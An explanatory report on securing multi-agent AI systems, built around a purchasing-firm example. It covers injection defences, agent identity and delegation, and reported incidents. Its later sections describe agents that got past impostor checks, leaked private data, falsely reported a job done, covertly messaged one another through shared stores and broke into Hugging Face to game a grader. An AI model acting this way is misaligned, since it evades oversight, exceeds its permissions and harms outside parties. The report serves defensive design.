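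Li and colleagues also included helpful instructions from outsiders, such as a shop's request to log in before paying. Some filters blocked these along with the attacks and reduced the agents' success to almost zero. A supplier might likewise write that orders should now go to a new address. A thief could send the same message, and the firm can't tell the two apart however carefully it reads, so it has to check with someone it already trusts.

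### Labels that travel with data

Information-flow labels restrict where data may go without fixing the whole plan in advance. Each item has a label that records how sensitive it is and whether it came from a trusted source. When an agent combines two items, the result takes the more restrictive value of each. If s stands for sensitivity and t for trusted, then

(s₁, t₁) combined with (s₂, t₂) gives (max(s₁, s₂), t₁ and t₂).

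A note might compare a price from a supplier's website, which is public and untrusted, with a price from the firm's contract, which is confidential and trusted. The note is then labelled confidential and untrusted, so the software shouldn't let it leave the firm or be used to authorise a payment. In effect, the label records that the two paths described in the previous section have met.

Microsoft's FIDES works this way. The company's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that developers could use it in Microsoft's Agent Framework. Narisetty and colleagues found no headline figure for how much work is lost by using FIDES. They also warn that it treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it, which is the reverse of a fail-safe default. A firm should set the default to untrusted and confidential, and accept that some harmless data will be blocked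 until someone labels it.

Labels alone don't specify who may receive an item or how often. *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a policy language, first called AgentFlow, that adds these limits. In its main example, an agent has to send the public parts of a private report to Alice once. The software checks that the text came from the program that removes private fields, that the address came from the company directory, and that the agent hasn't already tried to send it. Failed attempts count, so an injected instruction to retry can't get a second copy out.

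In a small trial of an earlier version, fixed attacks got an unprotected Qwen agent to send the private report in 15 of 20 runs. The agent never sent it when protected by Agenra or by a simpler check that the researchers wrote by hand. But with or without protection, it completed its real task in only 5 of the 20 runs under attack, compared with all five runs without an attack. In later trials with Claude models, no attack succeeded even without protection, so those trials couldn't show a benefit from it.

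Detailed permissions are also easy to break. Suppose a firm permits one order from supplier B and one from supplier A, and its software checks the permissions in that order and uses the first that fits. Someone then widens the supplier B permission to cover either supplier. An order from A now uses up that permission, so a later order from B fails, even though the change only allowed more. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues built a checker for such mistakes. Of 51 policy changes they wrote as tests, it approved all 21 that kept every workflow intact and none of the 30 that broke one.

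### Fixed forms, permitted destinations and approvals

Agents can also exchange fixed fields instead of free text. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) cites FAN, a system that converts incoming messages into a restricted format. Multi-CaMeL's separate data channel is a related idea, and its results give a rough measure of how much such restrictions reduce task completion. Moving from separate CaMeLs to Multi-CaMeL reduced it by a further 7 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and 16 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

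A form with a price up to £1,000, a date within the next year and one of 20 supplier numbers allows about 730 million combinations, or 29 bits. That is about as much information as six random letters, which leaves little room for an instruction. But an outsider still chooses the values, and the lion experiment showed that numbers alone can influence a model, so ordinary software should do the arithmetic where it can.

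Lists of permitted destinations limit where data can go, and the evidence on them comes mainly from individual attacks. In January 2026, Willison described an attack on Claude Cowork, an agent that by default could contact only certain sites, including Anthropic's service for developers. An attacker could supply the key to their own account on that service, get the agent to upload the user's files there, and collect them later. Google's coding tool Antigravity had a similar flaw in late 2025 because its default list included a site where anyone can create an address and read whatever is sent to it.

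A list should therefore name the account or person that may receive the data, not just the site. Even then, as *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out, an agent with permission to send email can hide private data in a plausible message. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, limits outgoing requests more strictly, but it doesn't stop injections from making ChatGPT's answers wrong. OpenAI's security chief said the mode removes some functionality and isn't meant for everyone.

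Human approval can cover what software can't judge, but people rarely catch a dangerous request among many routine ones, as Anthropic's test with paid developers showed. A firm can reduce the number of requests by telling the agent what the policy forbids. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes an agent that takes the labels into account when it plans. The agent can ask a person to vouch for a piece of untrusted data or to approve a single action. On AgentDojo, it took more actions without needing approval and completed as many tasks.

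An approval should also cover one exact action. In Agenra, a person approves a particular message to a particular recipient, and the approval expires after one attempt. If an agent edits the message afterwards, it has to ask again. This doesn't help if the person approves the wrong message.

### Rebuilding the purchasing environment

The purchasing firm can combine several of these designs. It replaces the shared board with forms that only Buyer can read, and starts from no access:

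- **Reader** handles each email in a new session, with no access to other emails or to what Records posts. It can enter only a price, a date and a supplier number, and the mail system checks the number against the sender's address.
- **Records** enters the current contract price, which the software labels internal. Data with this label can't leave the firm.
- **Buyer** compares the entries and selects a quote. It can't write to suppliers.
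- **The order software** fills in the order with the product code, the quantity and the supplier's own price. It asks the office manager to approve any recipient that isn't in the supplier directory.

Reader needs separate sessions because its inbox also contains quotes from rival suppliers. If one session had access to all the quotes and to the web, Reader could leak one supplier's quote to another without help from Records or Buyer.

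Buyer can't write its own orders because it has read the contract price. A language model can repeat or disguise anything in its context, so the software has to label everything Buyer writes as internal. Applied strictly, that label would block even the quantity, which depends on the firm's stock records. The firm therefore has to decide that suppliers may see the quantity, and have software calculate it so that Buyer can't, for example, order 412 packs to reveal a price of £4.12.

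Suppose supplier 14 sends the email from the previous section, which offers a discount if the order states what the firm pays now.

| Time | Old design | New design |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Reader posts the offer and its condition | Reader enters supplier 14, £3.90 and the date; the form has no field for the condition |
| 9:30 | Records sees the condition and adds the rival's price, £4.12 | Records enters £4.12, which the software labels internal |
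| 10:00 | Buyer sends an order that states £4.12 | Buyer selects supplier 14's quote, and the software sends an order at £3.90 |

The supplier may refuse the discount because the order doesn't meet its condition, and then someone at the firm has to sort it out. But the rival's price stays private even if the injection completely controls Reader, because Reader never has access to it.

### What a supplier could still do

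The new design limits what can pass from Reader and Records to Buyer, but some danger remains because the two paths still meet there. The easiest remaining attack is a false price, since the form accepts any believable number. A supplier can quote £3.90, win the order, and then invoice £4.50 or deliver worse paper. The firm can set its payment software to reject invoices that don't match the order, but someone has to open the box to notice bad paper.

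A supplier can also learn from whether its quote wins. Suppose Buyer always orders when a quote is below the current contract price, which the supplier knows is between £3 and £5. The supplier can quote £4 first, then £3.50 or £4.50 depending on the result, and keep halving the range. Eight quotes are enough to find the price to the penny. The supplier has to honour the quotes that win, which makes the information expensive, and a limit of one quote a week would make the search take about two months. The firm can't close this channel completely unless it stops choosing suppliers by price.

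Records still reads clauses that suppliers wrote, and an instruction hidden in one could make it enter £6 instead of £4.12, so that a poor quote looks like a bargain. A person could prevent this by entering each contract price once, when the firm signs the contract. A thief could also persuade the office manager to approve a false address in the directory, and the software would then follow its rules and send orders there.

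### What the agents can no longer tell one another

In the old design, Reader could mention that a supplier was about to discontinue a product, that the low price applied only to orders of 50 boxes or more, or that a strike would delay deliveries. Records could reply that the same supplier had delivered late twice. The new forms have no space for any of this, so Buyer may choose the cheapest quote without knowing why it is cheap.

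Groups need this kind of information most, as Anthropic's experiment with split facts showed. Discussion can also help with security, since agents that had been warned sometimes persuaded others to delete a self-spreading message.

Adding fields would let the firm recover some of what it lost. Minimum order and delivery time can be entered as numbers, and a short list of reasons for delay would cover most of the rest. For anything else, Reader could send the original email to the office manager, who can read it without passing its wording on to Buyer. This takes little of the manager's time if it happens twice a week, but if it happens with every second email, the manager is doing much of the purchasing again.

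## Identity, permission and delegation

The purchasing firm's new forms protect its contracts only if the software can distinguish Reader from Buyer, and supplier 14 from someone using supplier 14's name. Before allowing an action, the environment needs to establish which agent is acting, for whom, and what that agent may do.

### Three questions for every action

An ordinary login establishes who is acting, whom they act for and what they may do, so the three are easy to confuse. When an employee signs in to the payment system, the account identifies the employee, who acts for the firm, and the system looks up what the account may do. Agents need each of these established separately because one agent can act for several people with different limits.

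| Question | Answer for one order | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent is this? | Buyer | Another program uses Buyer's password |
| For whom does it act? | The office manager | A stranger poses as the office manager |
| What may it do? | Spend up to £500 with approved suppliers | Buyer's account can also edit the list of suppliers |

Buyer can prove that it is Buyer and still place an order that nobody asked for.

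### The Moltbook breach

Moltbook, the social network for agents, had no reliable answer to any of these questions. On 31 January 2026, researchers at the security firm Wiz found a key to Moltbook's database in the code that the site sent to visitors' browsers. *Hacking Moltbook*, Wiz's report, explains that Supabase, the database service, allows a site to publish this key as long as the site also sets rules for what each visitor may read or change. Moltbook had set none, so anyone on the internet could read and alter its data.

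The database held about 1.5 million tokens, secret strings that work like passwords. Anyone who copied an agent's token could post as that agent. The records also included the codes people used to claim ownership of an agent. Editing another account's post didn't require a token, which Wiz proved by changing a live post.

Moltbook closed the holes within about three hours of Wiz's first message. The first repair protected the tokens, but for another 75 minutes anyone could rewrite posts that thousands of agents might read. Securing a database doesn't disable tokens that someone has already copied, so a site also has to replace those.

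The exposed secrets included working keys for OpenAI's services, which agents had sent one another in private messages. An agent that can read its own keys can give them away, so the harness should store them and add them to requests without showing them to the model.

Wiz found that Moltbook's 1.5 million agents had about 17,000 owners, an average of 88 agents each. The site didn't check that an account belonged to an agent, so a person could post with a short script. Wiz concluded that Moltbook was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". The ownership figures don't prove this, since one person can own 88 agents that post without help, but without a check Moltbook had no way to distinguish those agents from people posting through scripts.

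The average may be misleading too. Neowin reports that Moltbook did not limit how fast anyone could create accounts, and that more than 400,000 were created in one case. If Wiz's total includes those accounts, they made up more than a quarter of the site's supposed population.

### One operator with many accounts

A Sybil attack uses many false identities to gain influence. Suppose 100 owners have one agent each, and 30 of the agents vote for a proposal. If an operator adds 41 accounts that also vote for it, the proposal has a majority, with 71 votes out of 141.

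Fake accounts can also build one another's reputations. If one owner had 88 agents, each agent's posts could get 87 upvotes from the others, more than twice the average for posts on the topics that Moltbook suggested.

False consensus is harder to spot because nobody counts the votes. An agent that sees 40 accounts recommend a supplier may treat them as 40 independent opinions. If one operator wrote them all, they provide no more evidence than one. Other agents may then repeat the recommendation sincerely, so a few planted accounts may be enough to sway a group, as sometimes happened in the letter-choosing experiment.

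The purchasing firm is vulnerable to the same trick. Buyer has instructions to compare three suppliers, but one company could send quotes of £4.50, £5.00 and £5.20 under three names. Buyer would then choose the £4.50 quote, having followed its instructions exactly.

Counting votes by owner instead of by account would have reduced Moltbook's 1.5 million potential votes to about 17,000. Operators would then have a reason to invent owners, so this works only if registering a new owner is difficult or expensive. A £1 fee might deter someone who wants 400,000 accounts, but not a supplier that needs three names to win a £10,000 contract. The firm can ask suppliers for company registration numbers and bank details, although one person can legally own three companies.

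Proving that an account belongs to an AI wouldn't solve the problem, because an agent can post whatever its owner dictates.

### Two weeks of attacks on working agents

Agents can also misjudge whom to obey. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six OpenClaw agents in a live laboratory, four on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts and used Discord, a chat service, to talk to people and one another. They could run any command on their own virtual machines and edit their own instructions. For two weeks, twenty researchers interacted with them, often trying to make them misbehave. The paper describes eleven cases in which something went wrong.

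In one case, a researcher changed their Discord display name to "Chris", the name of the person who owned an agent called Ash. Ash noticed that the account's permanent ID number hadn't changed and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a private channel under the false name. Ash couldn't see the earlier conversation there, so it accepted the name, deleted the files containing its memory and settings, and let the researcher reassign administrator access.

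Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent ID in the agent's instructions. It would be safer for the harness to check the sender's ID against the owner's before allowing any administrative command, because this check works even if the agent overlooks its instructions or someone persuades it to rewrite them.

Agents also disclosed private information to people who weren't their owners. One agent, Jarvis, managed a mailbox where the researchers had planted a social security number and bank details. When a researcher asked for the number directly, Jarvis refused. But when a researcher invented an urgent project and asked for a list of recent emails and then their contents, Jarvis sent everything, including the number. The same researcher used similar pressure to get 124 email records and the text of nine emails from Ash.

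The researcher who fooled Jarvis never claimed to be its owner, so a better identity check wouldn't have helped. The mailbox needed a rule about what other people could request. One such rule would let the software open the owner's emails only in conversations the owner had started.

One attack used Ash to reach other agents. A researcher persuaded Ash to help write a constitution for its Discord server and save a link to it in memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added "holidays" with special rules. On one holiday, agents were supposed to make other agents shut down, and Ash sent a manipulative email to an agent called Flux. Ash also removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned, and sent Jarvis the link without being asked.

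By saving the link, Ash in effect let anyone who could edit the document give it orders. Saving a fixed copy and requiring the owner to approve changes would have prevented this.

After the two weeks, a researcher posed as Chris again and told Ash about an invented emergency involving a named man. Ash emailed the accusation to its contacts, and several people asked about it within minutes.

These cases show that such failures can happen, but not how often. Several researchers had tried to impersonate the owner before one succeeded, and the team didn't record every failed attempt. Most of the cases described here involve Ash, which ran on Kimi, so they don't allow a fair comparison of models. The agents also had much broader powers than a careful firm would allow.

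Some attacks failed. One agent refused to send other agents a disguised injection, and it dismissed more than 14 variations on fake administrator commands because "fake authority tags don't grant authority". But one impostor did wipe an agent's memory, which is reason enough to close the gap between Discord channels, even without knowing how often such attacks succeed.

### Credentials that are harder to steal

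Moltbook used bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that such tokens don't prove who is using them and that people often leave them unprotected in logs and settings files.

Signed credentials are safer. Each agent has a private key for signing and a public key that others use to check its signatures. To set up Buyer, the firm signs a statement that a particular public key belongs to Buyer. Buyer's harness then signs each order with the private key, and the order software checks both signatures. Someone who intercepts an order can't use it to sign a different one, and a unique number on each order stops them from submitting it again.

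If Moltbook had stored only public keys, reading the database wouldn't have let anyone post as an agent. But an intruder who could also write to the database might have replaced an agent's public key with their own.

A signature also can't show whether someone has misled the agent. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) recommends giving each agent a short-lived identity tied to verifiable facts, such as a signature of its current code and model, and checking those facts before every critical action. This could detect a swapped model or an altered program, but it probably wouldn't have detected the attacks on Ash, which worked through its conversations, memory and instruction files. Checking memory and instruction files too would be difficult because an agent changes its memory all the time.

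### Authority that can only shrink

Delegation means passing on a task along with some of the authority to carry it out. Suppose the firm's purchasing manager lets Buyer spend £5,000 this month. At 9:00, Buyer urgently needs printer toner and gives a helper agent the job of buying it.

| | Manager's permission to Buyer | Buyer's permission to the helper |
|---|---|---|
| Spending limit | £5,000 | £500 |
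| Suppliers | Any in the directory | Supplier 14 |
| Expiry | End of the month | 10:00 today |
| May delegate | Yes | No |

The manager signs Buyer's permission, and Buyer's harness signs the helper's and attaches the manager's. When the helper orders, the software checks both signatures and confirms that the order satisfies both permissions. If L, S and T stand for each permission's spending limit, set of suppliers and expiry time, then the helper has

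limit = min(L₁, L₂), suppliers = S₁ ∩ S₂, expiry = min(T₁, T₂).

Each further delegation can lower these limits but never raise them. If Buyer mistakenly signed a permission for £50,000, the helper's limit would still be £5,000. NIST mentions a proposed standard, Transaction Tokens, which would carry this kind of information along a chain of people and agents so that authority shrinks as they pass it on.

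Checking each chain separately isn't enough to protect a budget, because Buyer could let each of 11 helpers spend £500, a total of £5,500. The software therefore has to deduct £500 from Buyer's balance when it creates each permission, and return whatever the helper doesn't spend.

One agent can also receive permissions through separate delegation chains. Suppose Buyer lets a helper place orders, and Records lets the same helper read a contract. Each has passed on only what it was allowed to, but the helper can now both read private data and place orders, while neither Buyer nor Records could do both. Giving the helper a new session for each permission, with no shared memory, keeps the permissions separate.

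If the toner costs £650, the helper has to ask the manager for permission to exceed its limit. SpruceID, a company that commented on NIST's plans, wants such requests to make sense to someone who hasn't followed the conversation. The manager should see the product, the price, the supplier and the reason for exceeding the limit, rather than just a button for approving more access.

The helper can still spend money badly within these limits. An attacker who takes control of it through prompt injection could make it waste £500 of the firm's money on useless toner, but couldn't make it send £5,000 to a stranger.

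### When agents share a credential

It would be quicker for Buyer to share its own token with the helper. The helper could then spend up to £5,000 with any supplier, and its access wouldn't end at 10:00. The order software would also treat every order as Buyer's, so the firm couldn't tell which agent had made a mistake. To stop the helper, the firm would have to cancel the token, which would stop Buyer too.

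The problem is worse if Buyer logs in with the manager's own password, because the orders then appear to come from the manager. NIST says that people commonly share their own credentials with agents, which makes it hard to tell later whether the person or the agent acted. Installing an agent on someone's own computer can have the same effect. Shapira and colleagues point out that OpenClaw, installed this way, can by default use every file, credential and service on the machine.

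NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, all linked to the person or system that operates it. It also warns that people will keep sharing passwords unless the safe method is just as easy.

### Taking permission back

Suppose the manager cancels Buyer's permission at 9:20. If the order software checks only the signatures and expiry times, the helper can keep ordering until 10:00, because cancelling a permission doesn't change the signed copies.

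The software could instead check a central list before each order. The list has to cover the whole chain, so that cancelling Buyer's permission also blocks the helper. Cancellations then take effect immediately, but if the list goes offline, the software has to refuse all orders or risk accepting one made under a permission the manager has cancelled.

Another option is to issue permissions that last five minutes and have the helper renew them. The helper could then keep ordering for at most five minutes after the manager cancels, but it would have to renew its permission 12 times an hour. Five minutes may be an acceptable risk for a £500 purchase, but probably not for access to contracts, since an agent can copy a contract in seconds.

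Revocation can't undo what the helper has already done. If it has spent £300, the software can return the unspent £200 to the budget, but someone has to ask the supplier to cancel the order. The helper may also have started other programs. When a researcher asked Ash to monitor a file, it launched two background scripts with no end point and reported that the job was complete. If such scripts have their own copy of a credential, they will keep running after the agent is stopped.

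### Identifying other people's agents

The firm controls the credentials of its own agents but not those of its suppliers' agents. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan, Kolt and colleagues proposed that each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, could have an identifier. People dealing with the system could use the identifier to look up information such as safety certifications or whom to contact if the system malfunctions. The researchers thought identifiers would be most worthwhile for AI systems that could have a large impact, for example by making payments or contacting people.

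The purchasing firm could use an identifier to link a supplier's agent to a registered company. The identifier wouldn't show that the agent's quote was honest, and an agent could operate without an identifier. The firm could refuse quotes from unidentified agents, but it would lose some legitimate suppliers at first.

The main objection is privacy. If someone's agent uses the same identifier to book a clinic, apply for jobs and buy books, those businesses could combine their records on that person. A register of agents' owners is also a target for thieves. Moltbook's exposed data included owners' email addresses and a table of identity verifications. If the site had collected more proof of identity to keep out fake accounts, more personal data would have been at risk.

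An issuer can reduce tracking across sites by giving each person a different identifier on each site. If the issuer allows only one identifier per person per site, the site can still detect duplicate accounts without learning who owns them. Cryptographic proofs can also show, for instance, that an agent's owner is an adult without revealing the owner's name or date of birth.

These methods don't remove the conflict between privacy and accountability. If nobody can link an identifier to a person, nobody can find the owner of an agent that commits fraud. If the issuer can make that link, people have to trust it not to misuse that power or lose the records. People can also sell or lend their identifiers. The conflict matters less for the purchasing firm's suppliers, which already put their names on invoices, than for someone whose agent asks a clinic a question.

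### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST has not yet produced a standard for agent identity. Its February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues), proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* says the project is meant to produce a practical guide for businesses, based on tests with commercially available technology.

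The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the announcement of a talk in November that still described the demonstration as planned. The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists its status as "Soliciting Comments" and has no fixed deadline. (SI stands for super intelligence, the page's term for AI.)

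In September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting access tokens from theft and misuse. Firms can also use existing standards such as OAuth 2.0, which lets people grant software limited access without sharing a password, and SPIFFE, which gives running programs their own identities.

Several groups are developing standards specifically for agents, and it isn't clear which will prevail. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes two independent proposals that are both called AAuth. One has become an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, and the other would extend OAuth. A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, has a third project called AIMS.

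The purchasing firm can give Reader, Records, Buyer and the helper separate credentials without waiting for these. Outside agents are harder to identify. NIST says that businesses have little or no control over the identity of consumers' agents and may struggle to tell them from people, particularly if the agents use their owners' passwords. The firm has much the same problem with its suppliers' agents, so it still has to confirm any change of bank details by calling the supplier on a number it already has.

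## Isolation, unplanned channels and stopping a run

Separate credentials let the purchasing firm tell its agents apart, but they don't stop the agents from communicating. Even agents on separate machines can do so if they can all write to the same service. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate communicated this way, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

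### How isolated agents share a channel

A sandbox is a virtual computer that limits what an agent's code can do and reach. If every agent has its own sandbox, none can open another's files. But agents usually need something from outside, such as software packages, and supplying every sandbox from one service is convenient. That service becomes a channel between agents if one can change anything in it that another can see.

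OpenAI's sandboxes got their packages from a store called Artifactory. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, explain that an agent with only the permissions needed to install packages could create folders there and leave messages in the folder names. Even before anyone had left a message, agents could see what others were installing, because Artifactory doesn't hide users' activity from one another.

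Agents could even leave messages through read requests. Some requested web pages with made-up names, and Artifactory stored those names where other agents could find them. Read-only access therefore doesn't stop agents from communicating if the service keeps a record of requests that other agents can see.

A diagram of the kind used earlier to trace leaks would need about 400 million arrows to connect 20,000 agents that share such a store, though a designer who looked only at the sandboxes would draw none.

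### The message board at OpenAI

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report trace the message board back to May. During a training run, an agent couldn't get a file it needed for its task, so it left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Others found such notes and began leaving their own. OpenAI had several chances to stop what followed.

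| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged notes and reached the internet | One team noticed |
| 27 June | Scanned the internal network | On-call staff traced an alert to a test whose agents were using the board, but advised that the test could continue |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Rebuilt it, which wiped the board, and resumed testing |
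| 8 July | Set up new boards | Didn't notice |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Didn't notice |
| 19–20 July | Took control of a group of OpenAI's research computers | Traced an alert to the agents and stopped the test |

OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the board or understand its significance, although other staff had seen it twice. They fixed the security flaws they had found, but the next agents again shared a single store. A new board appeared within a day of the first agents starting.

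The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each has to break into a piece of software using a specified flaw. Its developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into that way. They hadn't intended this, but it is often hard to tell in advance whether a flaw is usable. On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on one of these impossible tasks started the main board by asking for ideas.

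Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Wijk and colleagues report that by 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. An agent with a large budget took over as organiser and handed out hundreds of assignments. The agents used commands such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid interfering with one another, though some ignored them. Some also ran experiments to get results that might help the group, even though doing so would probably ruin their own task.

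Most of this effort went into finding a general way to get impossible tasks marked as solved. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, because they expected it to reject the answers they already had. They ran code on 41 of the company's production machines and obtained some private data. OpenAI's grader didn't run the check they expected, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

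### Why so many agents joined

Some agents seem to have followed their peers. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board around the time of the attack took part. Participation had been about 20% until one agent showed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. Another agent hesitated to run unauthorised code, then treated a peer's "GO" message as permission. Anderson quotes an agent that gave "peers doing it" as a reason to continue.

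The jump from 20% to 90% doesn't prove that peers' example was the cause, because the discovery also made the attack more likely to work. Researchers could separate these two explanations by giving lone agents the same discovery, without any messages from peers, and seeing how many used it.

Some agents left after calling the attack unethical, and OpenAI reports that others took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

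OpenAI also blames its training, which teaches models to split up a task and delegate the parts to other agents. It believes the models carried this habit over to settings where they should have worked alone. In one training run that contributed to the research model behind most of the attack, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

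That shows that the behaviour grew during training, but not that the delegation exercises caused it. The research model also trained during the weeks when the first board existed, so it may have learned directly that leaving notes in Artifactory helps. OpenAI could test these explanations by training one model without the delegation exercises and another without a shared store.

Anderson adds a third explanation, selection. An agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so the agents there were probably easier to recruit than most. OpenAI's figures support this. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to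 take part.

Selection best explains which agents reached the board, but not why most of them changed course within a day. It also means the 90% figure applies to persistent agents that were mostly stuck. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 on the board were at most about 6% of the total.

### Missing monitors and a short investigation

OpenAI had turned off the filters that block dangerous hacking because it wanted to measure what the models could do. The monitors that read agents' reasoning weren't running on these tests either, and Anderson says OpenAI disabled monitoring deliberately. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, since OpenAI improved its monitoring methods after studying the incident. Staff also let the test continue after an alert reached them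 in June.

The test environment's other defaults also affected behaviour. When OpenAI later reran ExploitGym with the harness and standing instructions that ChatGPT uses, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases.

The outside investigators, two from the testing organisation METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They had agreed on seven questions, which didn't include how the behaviour arose in training or whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. The explanation of how the behaviour arose therefore relies on OpenAI's own account.

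The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had altered a few of them, and many were far too long for a person to read. The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis, although that model had taken part in the attack, and they found mistakes in its work. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report, but the investigators say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. Their counts are approximate, and they are less sure of the agents' motives than of the main events.

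### Agents that met on a public website

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed a smaller case in which agents didn't have to break out of anything to communicate. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise on simulated networks. AISI isolated the agents from its other systems but gave them internet access so they could download tools.

One agent posted public messages on GitHub, a code-sharing site, offering to work with other agents on the same exercise. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts and files, which later agents found and followed. An agent running Claude Mythos 5 published its own GitHub login so that others could use it, iTnews reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

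Across 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, but the maintainer rejected it. Nine of the 10 runs were among the 43 that used Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other was among the 35 that used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so OpenAI's training methods can't be the whole explanation. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably trains its models to delegate in a similar way, but this is unconfirmed.

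Impossible tasks can't fully explain the behaviour either. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led agents to believe the exercise had no legitimate solution. But agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

AISI did not monitor the runs in real time. The activity began on 25 July, and general security software flagged unusual traffic on 28 July. Staff ended every run within an hour of that alert.

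### Finding and closing the channels

A designer can start by listing everything that one agent can change and another can observe. The purchasing firm's Reader now handles each email in a separate session, and the list might look like this:

| Shared service | How a session could leave a message | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Package store | Create a folder with a chosen name | Give each session a read-only copy |
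| Web cache | Request a page with a made-up address | Give each session its own cache |
| Supplier directory | Propose a supplier with a message as its name | Show proposals only to the office manager |
| Public websites | Post a comment | Provide saved copies of pages |

Any of these could carry one supplier's quote to a session that is reading a rival's email.

Keeping stores separate is more dependable than blocking each misuse of a shared one, as OpenAI's failed repair in July suggests. Separate stores use more space, and an agent that needs a missing package has to wait for someone to add it. Agents that need to cooperate can still have a shared channel, but the designer should choose one that people can monitor.

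Taking agents offline also closes off public websites. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October 2026, describes an offline environment for training and testing the company's most advanced models. OpenAI had its strongest models attack the environment, and they found ways to escape virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate across isolated tasks. People would probably have missed some of these routes, so a designer should have agents test the inventory too.

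Reader could work offline from saved copies of suppliers' pages, but it might then miss a price change from that morning. AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default.

### Tasks an agent can give up on

An agent that can't complete a task as intended and has no way to report the problem can only fail or look for another route. AISI plans to check that its tasks can be solved by the intended method. These checks won't catch every mistake, so agents also need an honest way to stop. OpenAI is expanding training that rewards models for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

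The reward for correctly reporting an impossible task has to be large enough to make stopping worthwhile but not so large that agents abandon hard tasks. Suppose an agent thinks there is an 80% chance that its task is impossible, and would solve it half the time if it is possible. If it keeps trying honestly, it has a 10% chance of success. If a correct report earns half marks and a wrong one earns nothing, it can expect 40% of the marks by stopping and reporting the task as impossible.

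If the agent thinks there is only a 40% chance that the task is impossible, it would expect 30% of full marks from trying and 20% from stopping, so it should keep going. If correctly reporting an impossible task earned full marks, stopping would be worth 40%, and the agent would give up on a task that was probably solvable. To score these reports, the designer can include some tasks known to be impossible and have people check a sample of the rest.

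The purchasing firm's order form needs the same option. If the office manager asks for paper at £3 and nobody sells it at that price, Buyer should be able to select "no acceptable quote" and return the job.

### Rate limits and alarms

A limit on how much each agent can write would have slowed the board without stopping it. In the first three hours, its users each posted about seven messages an hour on average. A cap of ten new entries an hour would have let most of these messages through, and a lower cap might have blocked some legitimate work.

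A limit of ten entries an hour per agent would have made sharing files much harder. The agents split files into pieces that fit into folder names, and an average file took nearly 190 entries. One agent would have needed about 19 hours to post a file that size, though several agents could have divided the work.

The designer can also set alarms for contact that shouldn't happen. For example, they can put a different random string in each sandbox and trigger an alert if one sandbox's string appears in another. An agent could avoid triggering the alert by encoding or paraphrasing what it shares, so the designer also needs to watch for unusual writes to shared services. Monitoring the agents' reasoning could have helped at OpenAI, where one agent reacted to the board by thinking, "We've found other agents!"

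Someone has to act on the alarm. Under OpenAI's new rule, staff who receive one of the most serious alerts should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, the test kept running because the on-call staff saw no need to stop it. The new rule will interrupt some harmless work, but a pause does much less harm than another break-in would. OpenAI is also working on a system that ends a test if nobody responds.

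### A stop order that reaches every agent

OpenAI took much longer than it should have to stop the agents in July. After the alert on 19 July, it ended the active ExploitGym tests, disabled 311 parts of Artifactory that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts they had created. By 23 July, staff had reported that everything running the research model and related models was shut down. Six days later, they found one more version running and stopped it.

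OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, reports that the company now trains frontier models without live internet access and automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For other concerns, a central system can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it.

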